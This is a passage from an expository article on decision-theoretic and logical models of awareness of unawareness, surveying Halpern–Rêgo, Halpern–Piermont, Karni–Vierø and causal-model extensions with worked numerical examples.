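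### States with different vocabularies

In *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (final version 2013), Halpern and Rêgo repaired the defect by giving each state its own vocabulary. Suppose the doctor has thought only of surgery and considers two states possible.

| State | Vocabulary | The doctor is aware of | The oncologist is aware of |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ | surgery | surgery | surgery |
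| d₂ | surgery, q | surgery | surgery, q |

As before, his list is the same at both states. It contains everything there is to think of at d₁ but not at d₂. Because he considers both states possible, he is unsure whether he has overlooked something.

The letter q is only a label for something the doctor does not understand, so replacing it with another unused label would not change what he knows. The number of labels does matter. If he thinks that the oncologist may be aware of something he is not, and that a researcher may be aware of something else that neither of them has thought of, he needs a state with two labels. He can also have partial information about what a label stands for. For example, he may know that the oncologist knows some sentence to be true without knowing which one. Halpern and Rêgo note that a person may eventually have enough such information to describe the unknown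 thing to others. People then usually invent a name for it, a change of language that the logic does not cover.

They add the condition that the doctor must not use the same label at every state he considers possible. If he did, "q or not q" would be true at all of them, so he would know this tautology and count as aware of q. Making him certain that he has overlooked something therefore requires replacing d₁ with a state like d₂ that uses a different label, r. With this condition and partitional information, being aware of a sentence is the same as knowing that it is true or false, as in the lattice model. The part of the logic without variables also has the same axioms as that model. The doctor's suspicion can therefore be added while still treating unawareness as a missing dimension.

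In 2009, Halpern and Rêgo wrote that it was unclear how to represent knowledge of unawareness directly in the lattice. Schipper later took up the problem in *Interactive Awareness of Unawareness*.

Board and Chung independently found the same defect and also let the language vary between states. But in their logic, people are unaware of objects rather than sentences, and each state has its own set of objects. This suits the referral well. The doctor understands what a drug is and what it means for one to help, so "there is a drug I have not thought of that would help" uses only concepts he has. The logic works less well for someone who lacks the concept of a drug, because she is missing a property, not another object.

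### Shadow propositions

*Dynamic Awareness*, by Halpern and Evan Piermont, adds probabilities and separates the labels from real propositions. A shadow proposition stands for something a person has not conceived of. Any state she considers possible contains the real propositions she is aware of and perhaps some shadow propositions.

Suppose the doctor sees the oncologist order a test that looks pointless. The doctor thinks he has probably considered everything relevant, so he doubts there is a good reason for the test. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

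| | Good reason | No good reason |
|---|---|---|
| No shadow proposition: he has thought of everything | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| One shadow proposition: he has missed something | 0.15 | 0.05 |

He assigns probability 0.35 to there being a good reason. Then someone mentions a rare disease he had never heard of, without saying whether the patient has it. Under Halpern and Piermont's rule, he keeps only the states with enough shadow propositions to account for the news. He rescales their probabilities as in ordinary conditioning and replaces the shadow proposition with the real one. The probability of a good reason rises to 0.15/0.20 = 0.75.

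Reverse Bayesianism would have kept the ratio of these two opinions at 35 to 65. Like Steele and Stefánsson, Halpern and Piermont think that a new idea can itself be evidence, so they reject this requirement for people who reflect on their own awareness. Under their rule, the evidence is the fact that the doctor had missed something. He had already connected having missed something with the oncologist's having a good reason, so he changes his opinion by ordinary conditioning on that fact.

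If a state contains two shadow propositions, the doctor must also decide which one the disease corresponds to, and he can divide the state's probability between the two interpretations. The rule does not constrain people who gave probability zero to having missed anything, such as the unsuspecting buyer. Each of the doctor's remaining states had only one shadow proposition, so after the discovery he is certain that he has thought of everything. A modeller who wants him to stay suspicious has to include states with more shadow propositions from the beginning.

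### From past surprises to future ones

A person needs some reason to think that she has missed something. The doctor's reason is that the oncologist has had more training, but often nobody better informed is available. Simon Grant and John Quiggin proposed in 2013 that people can rely on induction. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø 2021) describes how players in Grant and Quiggin's games infer by induction that they may be unaware of parts of the game. Induction can also give the players reason to believe that particular actions lead to unforeseen contingencies.

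The argument is persuasive up to a point, because someone who has repeatedly been wrong in believing her list complete has little reason to trust that belief today. The buyer in the lattice could go through a hundred discoveries and be as sure of her list after the last as before the first. But the argument assumes that future discoveries will be like past ones, and she cannot tell from a record of surprises whether there is less left to discover or more. As explorers mapped the Earth, fewer regions remained to be found, whereas the discovery of atoms opened up questions that nobody had been able to ask.

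### A consequence called "none of the above"

In *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014, published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2017), Karni and Vierø take this inductive reasoning for granted and ask how a person's suspicion that they are unaware of something would show in their choices. They keep their earlier construction of states from acts and consequences but add a consequence x, "none of the above", which stands for whatever the person cannot yet describe. It may cover one unknown consequence, many or none.

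In their example, a patient chooses between a drug that has been in use for years and a newly approved one that did better in tests. Each can work, fail or have an unforeseen effect, which gives 3² = 9 states. The patient is confident that the old drug will not have an unforeseen effect. Suppose his probabilities are as follows.

| | New drug works | New drug fails | New drug has an unforeseen effect |
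|---|---|---|---|
| **Old drug works** | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| **Old drug fails** | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| **Old drug has an unforeseen effect** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A success has utility 1, a failure 0 and the unforeseen effect v. The old drug has expected utility 0.67 and the new one 0.70 + 0.1v, so he takes the old drug if v is below −0.3. Without the placeholder, he would consider only the four states in which each drug works or fails. If he kept their relative probabilities, he would give the new drug a 78% chance of working and the old one 67%, so he would choose the new one.

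A patient's choices can reveal that he suspects there may be outcomes he hasn't thought of. He might prefer to bet that a new drug will work rather than that an old one will, but still take the old one. If he believed that each drug must either work or fail, taking a drug would be equivalent to a bet that yields success if the drug works and failure if it doesn't, so his two choices would conflict. Karni and Vierø infer that he must have some further possibility in mind.

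He does believe that the list omits a consequence, but he may be able to describe that consequence. For example, he may be afraid of nausea, which the experimenter left off the list. Karni and Vierø note that the same mathematics applies to someone who worries that she has forgotten a consequence she knows well. The test therefore detects a belief that the list is incomplete, whatever the reason for that belief.

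### What fixes the utility of the unknown

It is hard to elicit a preference about something nobody can describe. Karni and Vierø require that every bet can be settled, so one can promise the patient an unforeseen consequence x, whatever it turns out to be, only in states where something unforeseen happens. No act therefore yields x for certain.

Suppose he compares two contracts that differ only if one of the drugs has an unforeseen effect. In that case, one gives him a failure, and the other gives him a success with probability 1/3 and the newly discovered consequence with probability 2/3. If he is indifferent, then 1/3 + (2/3)v = 0, so v = −0.5. An axiom called separability requires his preference between the contracts to be the same whatever they both give him in the other states, so v is a single number.

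Karni and Vierø interpret v as an attitude towards the unknown, such as fear or excitement, not as an estimate that the discovery could later confirm. Once the patient learns what the side effect is, the side effect gets its own utility, which their axioms do not connect to v. Using a single number is also restrictive. Someone may expect unpleasant surprises from a new drug and delightful ones from a new country, but the model assigns both the same value.

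A 2015 model by Grant and Quiggin, as Karni and Vierø describe it, has two unforeseen consequences, one better than every familiar consequence and one worse. People prefer every act with no surprises to any act that could bring an unfavourable one, and they cannot say how likely the surprises are. The patient would refuse the new drug however well it had done in tests. Karni and Vierø's version seems more plausible here, since people do take new medicines.

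Once the patient can describe a particular side effect, the nine states become 4² = 16, and "none of the above" no longer includes that side effect. Karni and Vierø measure his sense of ignorance by his willingness to bet on something unforeseen. After a discovery, this sense of ignorance, and with it the probability of an unforeseen effect, may fall, as it did for explorers of the Earth, rise, as it did after the discovery of atoms, or stay the same. Their original model of reverse Bayesianism is the special case in which the sense of ignorance is always zero.

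Vierø extends the model to many periods. A person has to plan for choices among consequences she can't yet distinguish, and she revises her plans whenever she discovers one. Vierø applies this to an investor who thinks an asset may one day pay a kind of dividend nobody has seen before. The asset's price and people's expectations of it fluctuate more than they would without such discoveries.

### A placeholder is not a missing dimension

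Karni and Vierø add one placeholder consequence, x, which means "none of the above". Their construction then generates every state in which at least one act leads to x, so the added states are not entirely arbitrary. Including x makes the answers to "what will this drug do?" exhaustive by definition. When the patient discovers a side effect, he splits states that he had already described in part, whereas in the earlier model he added new states beside the old ones. The content of x is still arbitrary, since one label covers everything he has not thought of.

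A placeholder x, meaning "none of the above", works well when someone has overlooked a possible answer to a question, but poorly when she has overlooked the question itself. Suppose the buyer expects a share to be worth $100, $120 or x. The placeholder covers a value of $80. But if there is both a lawsuit and an innovation, the share is worth $100, which she expected was possible. She therefore notices nothing unforeseen, even though the lawsuit she never thought of has cost her $20. Discovering what x stands for splits only the states that contain x, whereas discovering a missing dimension can split every state, including those that look complete.

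The model also does not cover unknown acts. The patient can suspect that drug B has an unknown effect, but not that a drug C exists. Karni and Vierø left this for later work, and according to Vierø, nobody had dealt with it by 2021.

A shadow proposition can represent a hidden question more faithfully. The buyer could consider two states in which the share is worth $100, one where some shadow proposition is true and one where it is false. But the logic does not specify how much she should pay to protect herself against whatever the shadow proposition stands for.

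### Suspecting that one's causal models are incomplete

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) applies the idea of a placeholder to beliefs about cause and effect. A causal model consists of variables and equations that each determine the value of one variable from the values of others. An agent assigns probabilities to the models she has in mind, chooses an action and observes some of the results.

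In one example, a governor in colonial India offers a bounty for dead cobras. He has not considered that people might breed cobras to collect it. Breeding is therefore a missing dimension, a variable that his model lacks. He expects a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. Breeders let many snakes escape, the cobra population grows, and his actual utility is −5. None of the models he had in mind can explain the result, so he abandons them.

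A more reflective agent allows for such a result in advance, though she cannot say what it would be. Halpern and colleagues give her two further quantities: ξ(a), the probability that action a leads to something her models cannot explain, and v*, the value she places on such an event. The value of an action is then

ξ(a)v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (its expected value under the models she has in mind).

Suppose the governor had put ξ at 0.3 for the bounty and at zero for doing nothing, with v* = −5. If we ignore later periods, the bounty would have been worth 0.3 × (−5) + 0.7 × (−1) = −2.2, and he would have left the snakes alone. An agent with a more favourable view of surprises may seek them out, but only if the familiar options are poor enough. She also revises ξ as she gains experience. She can settle into a routine when her results no longer change her beliefs or her expectation of being surprised,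 even if that expectation is above zero.

The two quantities do not show whether she lacks a variable or has misunderstood how familiar ones are connected. They also concern only results that her models rule out, and she may never see one even if her set of models is incomplete. In another of the paper's examples, an agent chooses repeatedly between left and right, each of which pays off half the time. She considers only two models. In one, right pays off 75% of the time and left 50%, and in the other these figures are reversed. As she keeps choosing right and it pays off only half the time, she becomes nearly certain that left is better and switches. The same then happens with left, so she alternates between them forever. Both models are wrong, but neither rules out any single result, so an agent who waits for a result her models cannot explain would never discover that they are wrong.
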